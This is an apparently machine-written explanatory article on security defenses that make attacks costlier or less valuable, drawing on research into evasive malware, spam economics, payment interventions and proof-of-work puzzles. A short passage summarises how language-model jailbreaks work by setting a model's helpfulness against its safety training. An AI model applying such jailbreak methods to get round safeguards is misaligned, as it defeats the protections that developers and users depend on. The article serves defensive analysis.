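# Designing Defenses That Impose Tradeoffs on Attackers

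## What it means to impose a tradeoff on an attacker

A defense imposes a tradeoff on an attacker when doing better at one goal, such as evading a detector, means doing worse at another, such as getting something valuable from the attack. Most security measures aim only to make attacks fail. A defense that imposes a tradeoff may let many attacks through, but its designer tries to make those attacks cost more, earn less or expose the attacker. Versions of the idea appear in work on junk e-mail, malicious software and the misuse of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The hard part is distinguishing tradeoffs that attackers can't avoid from those they can escape as soon as they notice them.

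### Malware that hides from analysts

Malicious software, or malware, is a concrete example. To learn what a new specimen does, analysts run it on a machine that records its behavior. Often this is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can wipe and restart after each run. Sometimes it is an ordinary machine with a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step. Many malware authors therefore write programs that check for signs of an analysis machine and do nothing harmful if they find any, so the analyst sees nothing of interest and moves on.

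The trick also keeps the program inactive on any victim's machine that happens to show the same signs. *Scarecrow Deactivating Evasive Malware via Its Own Evasive Logic* calls the technique "a double-edged sword" because it helps malware avoid early detection but also narrows the range of machines on which the malware will act.

In *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*, Chen, Andersen and colleagues measured how often malware holds back when it detects analysis, then tested whether that behavior could be used to protect ordinary machines. They ran 6,900 samples, collected in 2006 and 2007, on plain machines, in virtual machines and under a debugger. Of the roughly 6,200 that gave usable results, about 40% showed less malicious behavior under the debugger and about 4% showed less in a virtual machine. The team then gave ordinary machines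 a few false signs of monitoring, using tools it called simple and superficial. Of the 2,625 samples that had held back under either kind of analysis, 656, or about a quarter, also held back on these machines. SCARECROW, a later tool based on the same principle, deactivated 89.56% of the evasive samples in its designers' tests, with little or no effect on common legitimate programs.

A plausible reason the figure is 40% for debuggers and only 4% for virtual machines is that hardly any victim runs everyday programs under a debugger, so malware that avoids debuggers loses almost no victims. Companies do real work on virtual machines, however. ServerWatch's *Malware Evolves with Virtual Machines in Mind* points out that malware that quits in a virtual machine will not infect the ones in a company's data center. Help Net Security's *Virtual machines no longer keeping malware at bay* reports the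 view of Candid Wueest, a security researcher at Symantec, that so many companies had moved to virtual machines that malware authors could no longer ignore them. Companies moved their servers for their own reasons, without intending to create a tradeoff for attackers, but the move meant that malware lost more potential victims by avoiding virtual machines.

Attackers have since looked for better signs that a machine is used for analysis. According to *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026), malware now checks for traces of human use, such as mouse activity and well-filled user folders, which a freshly reset analysis machine tends to lack. With checks like these, malware skips fewer real targets. The number of targets attackers lose by hiding therefore depends on how well the sign separates analysts' machines from victims' machines, which both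 attackers and defenders can influence.

### Blocking and imposing a tradeoff

A defender who wants to block attacks usually relies on a classifier, here a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. A spam filter classifies e-mail and keeps harmful messages out of the inbox, and a malware detector does the same job for software. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) distinguishes static analysis, which examines a file without running it, from dynamic analysis, which runs it in a controlled environment called a sandbox. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two kinds of language-model safeguards used together: training that steers a model away from harmful behavior, and separate filters that flag harmful inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what these safeguards should prevent.

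Classifiers make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier treats as harmful, such as an invoice sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through, and evasion means causing one on purpose. A defender can usually catch more attacks by making the classifier stricter, but this also causes more false positives, which is one reason blocking everything is rarely an option.

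A defense imposes a tradeoff, rather than blocking an attack, when the attack can still succeed but the attacker must give something up or accept a poorer result. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a malware author can infect the disguised machines by deleting the program's check for analysts' machines, but the program then also runs in full view on every analyst's machine.

Blocking also makes attackers work, since no filter is perfect and they spend time looking for the gaps. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) takes up a point from the computer scientist Butler Lampson that no real-world system is perfectly secure, so practical security means raising the threshold for a successful attack while considering the cost of the protection. On that view, blocking and imposing a tradeoff differ in degree, though the difference can be large. Against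 a plain filter, each attempt takes almost no effort, a failure teaches the attacker something without penalty, and a success keeps its full value and may work again. A defense that imposes a tradeoff changes at least one of these conditions.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the attacker and the defender each a cost function, which assigns a cost or benefit to every combination of input and label. Blocking aims to make the classifier label more attacks "harmful". An imposed tradeoff can work even when the classifier still labels an attack "harmless", because the inputs that can get that label are worth less to the attacker or cost more to produce.

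### The tradeoff curve

The tradeoff curve gives the most value an attacker can keep at each level of evasion. The level of evasion is the share of attacks that get past the detector, and value is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker.

Sometimes the curve is nearly flat, and the attacker gives up almost nothing to evade detection. Gimenez and colleagues compare two cases. A spammer who imitates a bank's logo can alter the image only slightly, because the recipient has to find it convincing. Nobody looks at the inside of a malware file, so its author can change much of it and lose little, as long as the program still works. Some of these changes are harder to make, and a few need the original source code. When the curve is this flat, the defender has no natural tradeoff to rely on and has to create one.

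The following numbers are invented. An attack that gets through at full strength is worth 100 to the attacker. "Average gain" is the value kept multiplied by the share of attacks that get through.

| Share of attacks that get through | Value kept, before the defense | Average gain per attempt, before | Value kept, after the defense | Average gain per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
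| 40% | 95 | 38 | 80 | 32 |
| 60% | 90 | 54 | 45 | 27 |
| 80% | 85 | 68 | 20 | 16 |

Before the defense, more evasion always increases the attacker's gain, and the attacker chooses 80% evasion, for an average gain of 68. After the defense, 80% evasion yields 16, and the attacker's best choice is 40%, which yields 32, less than half the original gain. The unchanged detector now stops 60% of attacks instead of 20%, because the attacker evades less to avoid ruining the product.

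A tester who looked only at the first column could miss the tradeoff. Attacks built for 80% evasion still get through 80% of the time, so a tester who counted only successes would conclude that the defense does nothing. Tests of real systems often count this way. Wei and colleagues scored a jailbreak as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request. They did not grade the answer's quality, though they remarked that the answers often looked informative and accurate. This was reasonable for studying how refusals fail, but it provides no measurements for the value column.

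The table also depends on an unstated assumption that the attacker cares about the average. A spammer who sends millions of messages probably does, but an attacker who needs only one success, even a poor one, may be content with a value of 20. The attacker's loss also doesn't always equal the defender's gain. Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, and note that their arguments extend to other cases. Those cases matter here because malware that is no longer much use to a thief may still wreck the machine it runs on.

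### The most an attacker can keep

The curve shows the most value an attack can keep at each level of evasion, so weaker attacks fall below it. If a defender tries one attack and finds that it loses 80% of its value, the defense may have lowered the curve, or the attack may just have been a bad one. The defender can find out which only by searching for better attacks.

How well the best attack can do depends on what we assume about the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can do. In Wei and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker can send messages through a chat interface but cannot see the model's internal numbers or training data. Barreno and colleagues recommend erring on the side of overestimating the attacker, as is common in security research. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces, shows where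 the curve really lies.

There is a published curve for industrial plants, where an intruder may send false sensor readings to the control system. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues studied detectors that compare each reading with a physical model's prediction and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. They assumed an intruder who knows the model, the statistical test and the alarm threshold, and who always stays below the threshold, wherever it is set. By definition, the detection rate against such an intruder is zero, so it can't serve as the measure of a detector, as it usually does. But to stay below the threshold, the intruder has to keep the false readings close to the model's predictions, which limits the damage.

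They therefore plotted two other quantities. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which measures how tolerable the detector is for the plant's operators. A better detector has a lower curve, because an undetected attacker can cause less deviation at the same rate of false alarms. Unlike the invented table, this plot holds evasion fixed at 100% and varies the defender's strictness.

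The mathematics shows how a design choice can lower the curve. Let *r* be the gap between a reading and its prediction, and *τ* the alarm threshold. A detector without memory raises an alarm when the size of *r* in a single reading reaches *τ*, so an attacker can be wrong by almost *τ* at every step, forever. A detector with memory keeps a running total *S* and updates it at each step *k*:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − *δ*)

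The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds *τ*. The designer sets the allowance *δ* above the average gap in normal operation so that ordinary noise does not build up in *S*. An attacker can raise *S* to *τ* once without triggering an alarm, but while *S* stays there, each further reading can be wrong by no more than *δ*. Urbina and colleagues found that detectors with memory limited undetected attackers better at the same level of false alarms, though most of the earlier work they reviewed had used detectors without memory.

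### Three ways to impose a tradeoff

Designers have tried to change each of the facts that make a plain filter easy to attack. One approach makes every attempt use some of the attacker's resources, for instance by requiring the sender's computer to complete a calculation before the server accepts a message. This matters most to attackers who need enormous numbers of attempts, because the resources used on each attempt reduce their net gain whether or not it succeeds.

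Another approach ties evasion to damage, so that the changes that get an attack past the detector also make it less damaging. Two examples are the malware that stays inactive on disguised machines and the false sensor reading that has to stay close to the truth. This is the approach that makes the curve fall as evasion rises.

A defender can also make trial and error risky for attackers. Attackers seldom know in advance what will get through, so they find out by trying. If failed attempts lead to a review or a ban, each attempt could expose them. This may not change the tradeoff curve, but it makes the best points on the curve harder to reach.

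In all of these, the attacker has competing objectives, such as getting past the defense and getting something worth having, and the conflict between them helps the defender. Wei and colleagues use "competing objectives" to describe a weakness in language models that helps the attacker. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some jailbreaks work by setting the first two aims against the third.

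### When the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy about how it works. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Designers can follow it without publishing their work, as long as they assume that the opponent will learn how the system works. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. The opposite policy, security through obscurity, depends on the attacker not knowing how the defense works. Specialists still argue about how much secrecy is worth as an extra layer.

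The disguised machines are a good test of the principle because malware authors could learn that some ordinary machines carry false signs of monitoring. Chen and colleagues conceded that their disguise was shallow and that a closer check could expose it. But they argued that malware should still quit at any suspicious sign, because running on an analyst's machine by mistake is far worse for the attacker than skipping a victim by mistake. They also argued that an obviously faked sign is itself evidence that somebody is guarding the machine.

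The first answer doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, which is a strength, but it does rely on disguises being rare. If half of all victims used one, malware that skipped disguised machines would lose many targets, just as it did by skipping virtual machines. Malware authors would then have a strong reason to look for a test that distinguishes a disguised machine from a real analyst's. The second answer also fails once they look for such a test, because a fake that only ordinary users install identifies the machine as a target.

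SCARECROW puts the same disguise on users' machines and analysis machines to keep attackers from telling them apart. The paper reports that leading fingerprinting techniques could no longer distinguish the two. If techniques that nobody has tried yet also fail, even an attacker who has read the design has to run on both kinds of machine or on neither. If an easy test does separate them, the tradeoff lasts only until somebody finds it.

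## Estimating what the attacker earns and pays

Whether a tradeoff changes an attacker's behavior depends on how much profit there is to lose. Multiplying the value of a successful attack by the chance of success gives the average gain, but attackers also pay for each attempt, and sometimes they get caught. A fuller estimate is:

expected profit per attempt = *pV* − *C* − *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of a success, and *C* is the cost of the attempt. The attacker is caught with probability *q* and then loses *L*. An attempt can be one e-mail, one fake account or one request to a language model, as long as every term uses the same unit.

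Defenders can estimate *p* by running test attacks against their own system or by observing a real campaign. *V* is what the attacker keeps from a sale after paying any partners. If attackers rent their tools, *C* has a market price. Otherwise, it is mostly the cost of labor, such as the work of finding a jailbreak. Defenders can get *q* from their own records of how often and how quickly they catch attackers. *L* is the value of what attackers lose when caught, such as frozen money or a banned account, and it is often small because attackers prefer disposable resources.

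Requiring a computation from every sender raises *C*, forcing attackers to give up some damage to evade the defense makes *V* fall as *p* rises, and reviews and bans raise *qL*.

### What a spam campaign earned

For years, the price of sending spam and the commissions on sales were roughly known, but *p*, the share of recipients who bought anything, was not. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it from inside Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers under one operator's control. Storm's worker machines sent the spam, and other infected machines, called proxies, relayed instructions to them from the operator's servers. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the instructions passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. This did not change how much spam the workers sent.

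One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they clicked "Checkout". The team counted each click as a sale, without knowing whether the payment would have gone through. Over 26 days the workers received instructions to send 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The site had 10,522 visits, not counting automated ones, and 28 visitors tried to buy goods worth $2,731.88 in total.

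That is one sale per 12.4 million messages, or revenue of about $7.86 per million. Spammers of this kind usually work on commission, and the team assumed that the spammer and the shop split the revenue evenly. The spammer's share, *pV*, is then about $3.93 per million messages. Hiring somebody to send a million messages cost a little under $80 at the time, so a spammer who paid for this service would have lost about $76 per million.

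Storm still kept sending pharmacy spam. The team attributes this to the botnet's owners advertising for themselves and paying no rental price. The pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of e-mail domains as the messages Storm used to infect new machines, which only its owners had reason to send. An extra message costs the owners almost nothing. Their main expense is building and maintaining the software, which the team guessed costs as much as two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet and a full year, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million, half of it for the spammers.

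Filters were already blocking nearly all of the pharmacy messages sent to the team's test accounts. Gmail let 0.00683% into the inbox, Yahoo 0.00173% and Hotmail none. But a tiny success rate can still be profitable when attempts are almost free, so a defender could not tell from those rates alone whether the problem was solved.

Getting caught also did the attacker little harm. Of the 40,864 workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist of spam-sending machines. Those added during the study were typically listed within an hour and a half. So *q* was high, but *L* was only part of one stolen computer's usefulness, and Storm's infection campaigns could add an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

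These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns. Response rates differed widely even within their own data. One of Storm's fake-postcard campaigns sent 83.7 million messages, and about 316 people ran the program it offered, a response rate some 47 times that of the pharmacy spam.

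### Finding a cost the attacker cannot avoid

If sending is nearly free and machines are disposable, a defender has to look for something else the spammer needs. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything that has to work between a click on a spam link and the arrival of the goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, identified who registered and hosted the sites, and placed orders to see which banks took the money. They judged each possible point of attack by the cost of replacing what the spammer would lose and by the sales missed in the meantime. The sum of these is close to *L* in the profit formula.

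| What the seller needs | Share held by one large provider | Getting a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% of domains, at one Russian registrar | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% of web servers, at one Romanian company | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Over 60% of domains, at one bank in Azerbaijan | At least five days at the quickest providers found, often weeks |

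Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. This is a share of spam volume, not of money, and it assumes that all sites in a sales program use the same bank. The test purchases supported that assumption with only two exceptions.

Domain registration was also concentrated, but registrars are a worse target than banks. Closing domains takes a lot of work, and a seller can replace a lost one for less than a dollar. Banks are harder to replace because few will knowingly accept this kind of business, and opening an account involves checks and delays. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

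Sellers also had no good substitute for card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites data from a large online pharmacy that took more than 95% of its revenue through card networks. Sellers can't easily change how their customers are used to paying, so the bank account is hard to do without.

A designer can ask the same questions about each thing an attacker needs for other attacks: how many suppliers there are, how long a replacement takes, and what the attacker leaves behind when forced to switch. A cost that looks large will not last long if the attacker can switch to a cheap substitute.

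### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Soon afterwards, companies whose products were being counterfeited began to test the idea. They bought goods from the offending sites to learn which bank took the payment, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programs, 25 for medicines and 15 for counterfeit software. They made 429 successful purchases of their own and obtained records of many of the complaints.

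All but a handful of accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The team then checked which bank each program used for its next payment, and compared these cases with ones where an account had gone out of use without a complaint. Programs reappeared at the same bank in 10% of cases after a complaint (5 of 48), compared with 36% without one (67 of 185). They moved to a new bank in 69% of cases after a complaint, compared with 45% without one. The share with no further successful purchase was similar, at 21% and 18%.

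So a complaint usually made a program change banks rather than close. The exception was software, where 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints had no successor, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These numbers are small, and the accounts that drew complaints were not a random sample, but other evidence points the same way. One large software company had pursued every program it could find and then each new account those programs opened. One program told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed.

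Even a program that found a new bank could lose a lot of money. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant accused of crime can lose all the money held back. A hypothetical program with sales of $20 million a year would have about $1 million held at the bank if the delay were 180 days. McCoy and colleagues put the likely loss at more than $1 million in many cases. The investigator spent a few tens of dollars on a purchase and then had to follow it up.

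To keep investigators from buying, some pharmacy programs telephoned new customers to check their orders, and others asked for a scan of a driver's license or a prescription. These checks made test purchases harder but also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained on a forum that only about 10% of orders were going through at a program that demanded photo identification. Although this is a single complaint rather than a measurement, it clearly illustrates an imposed tradeoff, because the program could hide its bank account better only by selling less.

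Other ways around the complaints cost less. Two programs that sold software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents, though customers might not recognize the names. Many programs also began to disguise what they sold by using false category codes. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one. False codes break the card networks' rules, so many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out, even without a complaint from a brand owner.

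Payment interventions have also had an effect outside counterfeit goods. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) studied services that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Undermining the services' payment system limited what the operators could do and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

### The price of a fake account

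When attackers buy what they need on an open market, the price they pay is a direct estimate of part of *C*. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The median price was 4 cents per account, individual sellers' prices hardly changed, and 90% of orders arrived within three days.

The researchers then used patterns in how the sellers registered accounts to find several million more. Twitter closed 95% of the accounts traceable to the 27 sellers, including many that nobody had bought yet. The team immediately ordered 14,067 new ones, 90% of which were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later it ordered 6,879 more, of which 54% were suspended. The team saw no appreciable rise in price throughout.

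The unchanged price makes the purge look less effective than it was. If a buyer pays 4 cents per account and only one in ten works, each working account costs 40 cents. Two weeks later, with 46% working, it costs about 9 cents. These are upper estimates, because some sellers replaced accounts that failed within 48 hours, but they reflect the pressure on buyers better than the list price does. That pressure faded quickly. The purge destroyed the sellers' stock but did not make new accounts much harder to register, so the sellers made more. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require both costlier registration and detection at sign-up.

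Prices for other services suggest which barriers matter. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it, because a seller needs a working SIM card for each verified account. An ordinary Hotmail account cost 3 cents at most. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not check whether the non-Twitter accounts were genuine. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying what sellers need to register them in bulk.

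A higher price for accounts does not reduce attacks by the same percentage. If accounts make up a tenth of a spammer's costs, a 40% increase in their price adds only 4% to the total. The effect on attacks depends on how close the spammer was to breaking even.

### Attackers waste effort on the wrong people

Attackers, like defenders, have false positives. A fraudster's false positive is a person who takes up time and never pays. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out how much this matters. Call a target viable if attacking that person yields a profit, and let *d* be the share of viable people in the population. Attacking a viable person brings a net gain *G*, and attacking anyone else wastes the cost *C*. Attacking everybody is profitable only if

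*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the profit formula with *p* = *d*, *V* = *G* + *C* and no penalty for being caught. If one person in a hundred is viable, attacking everyone is profitable only if the net gain from a successful attack is more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to guess who is viable from signs such as location or employer. Suppose the attacker ranks people from most to least promising and works down the list. Further down, viable people get rarer, and at some point the next group no longer pays for the effort wasted on it. In Herley's notation, the attacker should stop when

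(change in *t*) / (change in *f*) = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

where *t* is the share of viable people attacked so far and *f* is the share of non-viable people attacked so far. As viable people become scarcer, the right-hand side grows and the attacker has to stop sooner.

The number of victims can fall much faster than the number of viable people. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attack, and the attacker's ranking puts a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker's best strategy reaches about 82% of them. If only 1% are viable, the right-hand side rises from 1 to 11, and on the same curve the best strategy reaches only about 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. This means a defense that protects some people can also make attacking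 many of the others unprofitable.

Herley answers the title question in a similar way. Sending the first e-mail of an advance-fee fraud costs almost nothing, but each person who replies requires a long exchange of messages. A believable story would attract many people who later become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start, so the fraudster spends time mainly on the most gullible. Herley also suggests that defenders could make fraud less profitable by adding to attackers' false positives.

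This is a model, not a measurement of real fraudsters, and it applies only when *C* is well above zero. In bulk spam, a wasted message costs almost nothing, so the attacker still does best by writing to everybody.

### When the estimates mislead

A single estimate of profit can hide large differences between attackers. The same pharmacy spam lost money for anyone renting Storm but apparently earned Storm's owners a living. A defense that raises costs will usually drive out the least efficient attackers first, and those who remain may account for most of the harm. A designer therefore needs to estimate profit for the attacker with the lowest costs and the most to gain, as well as for the typical one.

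Some attackers aren't after money. Thomas and colleagues mention earlier cases in which people used fake Twitter accounts to drown out political speech. At 4 cents each, 10,000 accounts cost $400, which is trivial for a government or a well-funded campaign. Sales figures can't be used to estimate *V* for such a buyer. It may be more useful to estimate the attacker's budget and ask whether the defense makes the attack impossible within that budget or only more expensive.

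Costs can also fall after the designer has measured them. The prices given here all date from 2008 to 2015, before language models could hold a convincing conversation. In Herley's account, the expensive part of advance-fee fraud is corresponding with each person who replies, which a language model can do. To use invented numbers, if a victim yields a net gain of $2,000 and each exchange costs $20 in labor, fraudsters need at least one viable person in every 101 who reply to break even. If software cuts the cost to 20 cents, they need only one in about 10,000. They would also have less reason to put skeptics off with an absurd story, so it would become worthwhile to send more believable messages to many more people.

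A fraudster who can hold conversations in less time still needs a way to collect the money, so a defense that relies on payment accounts should be less exposed to this change than one that relies on the attacker's time. But payment methods change too. When card payments failed, some of the programs that McCoy and colleagues followed tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. The programs' customers in 2012 were used to paying by card, and the bank account stays a bottleneck only as long as customers have that habit.

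## Charging a price for each attempt

A defender can raise *C*, the attacker's cost per attempt, by charging for every attempt. Few people wanted to pay money to send e-mail, so the early proposals required computing time instead. A proof of work is a computation that a sender must complete before the recipient accepts a request. The hope was that a few seconds of computation per message would hardly bother someone who sends ten e-mails a day but would make sending ten million impractical.

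### How proof of work works

Dwork and Naor proposed the first such scheme in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer combines the message with the time and the recipient's address, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function. It applies a "pricing function" to that string and sends the answer with the message. The recipient's program discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is not recent. Because the address is part of the input, a sender with a million recipients has to do the work a million times.

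A pricing function must be moderately hard to compute and easy to check. Computing many answers at once must not reduce the work per answer, or the heaviest senders would do the least work per message. Dwork and Naor's simplest example uses a large prime number *p*. Given a number *x*, the sender has to find a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. Checking *y* takes one multiplication, while finding it by any known method takes about a thousand or more for a prime of the length they suggest. A longer prime widens this gap, so the designer sets the amount of work by choosing the length. Dwork and Naor give an example target of ten seconds to compute an answer and a hundredth of a second to check it.

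*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler puzzle, which Back first proposed in 1997 without knowing of the earlier paper. The sender takes a string that names the recipient and the date, adds a random number and computes the hash. If the hash does not begin with *k* zero bits, the sender tries another number. Each try has one chance in 2ᵏ of succeeding, so a solution takes 2ᵏ tries on average, or about a million when *k* = 20. Each additional zero bit doubles the sender's work, but the recipient can always check a solution by computing a single hash. The recipient keeps a record of solutions so that nobody can use one twice, and uses the date to decide when to delete old entries.

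An e-mail sender usually has no live connection to the recipient, so they have to choose the starting string. Back points out that a patient attacker could therefore spend a year preparing solutions that are all valid on the same day. A website can prevent this by giving each visitor a fresh challenge, and can make the challenges harder when the server is busy.

### The price that would stop spam

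Twelve years after the first proposal, Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They started with a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, electricity costs 25 cents, and the connection costs less than 25 cents, for a total of about $1 a day. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants $100 a day in profit needs another $1 from each, so each machine has to bring in $2 a day.

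At the time, spammers charged advertisers as little as 0.005 cents per message. They had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if proof of work disrupted the market. About 0.003% of recipients bought something, so at 0.1 cents per message an advertiser would pay $33.33 for each sale. Some advertisers could afford that, such as companies that sold fake medicines for $59.95 and made them for $2.50. At this price, a machine would earn the $2 a day by sending 2,000 messages. To limit it to 2,000 messages a day, each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000).

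The result depends heavily on the assumed price. At 0.005 cents per message, a 2.2-second puzzle would be enough. Kanich and colleagues later measured a pharmacy campaign that ran on stolen computers and earned its spammers only about $4 per million messages. On the same assumptions, a puzzle of a fifth of a second would have made that campaign unprofitable if the spammers had bought their computers.

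Laurie and Clayton considered stolen computers the more realistic case. They supposed that spammers controlled a million of them and asked how long the puzzle would have to take to hold spam to 1% of legitimate mail, which was then about 25 billion messages a day. That limit allowed each stolen machine 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message.

They compared both limits with real use. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt. To measure how much use varied around that average, they used one weekday's records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

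| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer steals a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spam per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Room above the average honest sender | About 8 times | About 4 times |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The first column accounts for spammers buying machines that solve puzzles four times as fast as ordinary users' machines. The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines run around the clock, while many people turn on their computers shortly before sending mail.

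Even the 43-second puzzle would have done little against stolen machines. A million of them could still have sent two billion messages a day, equal to 8% of legitimate mail. According to Laurie and Clayton, the best commercial filters were already reducing spam to 6%.

The same reasoning applies to any uniform price. Suppose a puzzle takes *T* seconds on an honest user's computer. The attacker solves it *g* times faster and pays *w* for each second of computing. The puzzle then adds *wT*/*g* to the cost of each attempt, and if the attacker has no other costs, attacking stops being profitable once this exceeds the average gain *pV*. An honest user who makes *n* requests a day and can spare *B* seconds of computing cannot accept a *T* above *B*/*n*. A uniform price works only if some *T* satisfies

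*g* × *pV* / *w* < *T* ≤ *B* / *n*

For stolen computers, *w* is close to zero, so the left-hand side becomes very large and no value of *T* is acceptable. The puzzle still limits how many messages each machine can send, but an attacker can compensate by stealing more machines. Clayton wrote more bluntly that "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys" in the 2018 mailing-list discussion *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*.

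### Charging suspicious senders more

A designer can try to avoid this by requiring less work from honest users. Dwork and Naor already let each recipient keep a list of frequent correspondents who don't have to do any. Back objected that Laurie and Clayton's calculation ignored schemes that require work only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test pure proof of work, and that first-contact schemes might change the figures but would add many complications.

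Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, made the computing time required for each message depend on the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two models, a new sender's computer must work for 350 seconds per message. After 14 messages that the spam filter does not flag, the time drops to 10 seconds. One flagged message raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14. Liu and Camp used figures from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which contained an arithmetic error, but the 346-second puzzle is the same in both versions.

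They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. In their simulation, spammers had to compute for an average of about 349 seconds per message and honest senders for about 52. A stolen machine could send about 250 messages a day, the limit Laurie and Clayton required, while an honest one could send more than 1,600.

The scheme tolerates missed spam well. If the filter caught only half of all spam, a spammer would almost never get 14 messages in a row past it and would still need nearly the full computing time for each message. False positives do more damage. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, about half of an honest sender's messages would follow a recent flag, and the average computing time would rise to roughly three minutes per message. A new honest sender also has to send 14 messages at the full computing time before the requirement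 drops, which takes about 80 minutes in total.

Liu and Camp could justify treating newcomers harshly because, by one security company's count, more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was spam or malicious. But the scheme assumes that recipients can recognize a sender from one message to the next and share what they learn. It also assumes a good filter, and a filter that catches 99% of spam keeps most of it out of the inbox even without proof of work. Proof of work adds a limit on how many messages a spammer can send in the hope that a few get through. A freshly stolen computer may also come with its owner's good reputation. The spammer would lose that reputation at the first flagged message, and the owner would then have to do more work for each message too.

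Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed using the spam filter to decide which messages require proof of work, which avoids keeping a history for each sender. The scheme can therefore target spam only as accurately as the filter does. A writer for CircleID reported that Dwork herself came to doubt the original idea, agreeing that stolen machines had made proof of work unusable against spam.

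### Charging web crawlers

Proof of work has since returned as a defense against crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes a program that Iaso wrote after crawlers overloaded Iaso's server. Anubis sits in front of a website and sends each new visitor's browser a puzzle like Hashcash's. A browser that solves it gets a cookie, a small file that lets it in for one week.

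Techaro's notice to visitors, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, argues that the extra work is negligible for one person but adds up for anyone who collects pages on a massive scale. It also calls Anubis a "good enough" placeholder while the developers work on better ways to recognize automated browsers. Iaso's explanation relies less on the computing work. Iaso says that most AI crawlers cannot run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, and that many of the others lack the modern features Anubis needs. Anubis admits a crawler that solves the puzzle, because the crawler is then working like a browser.

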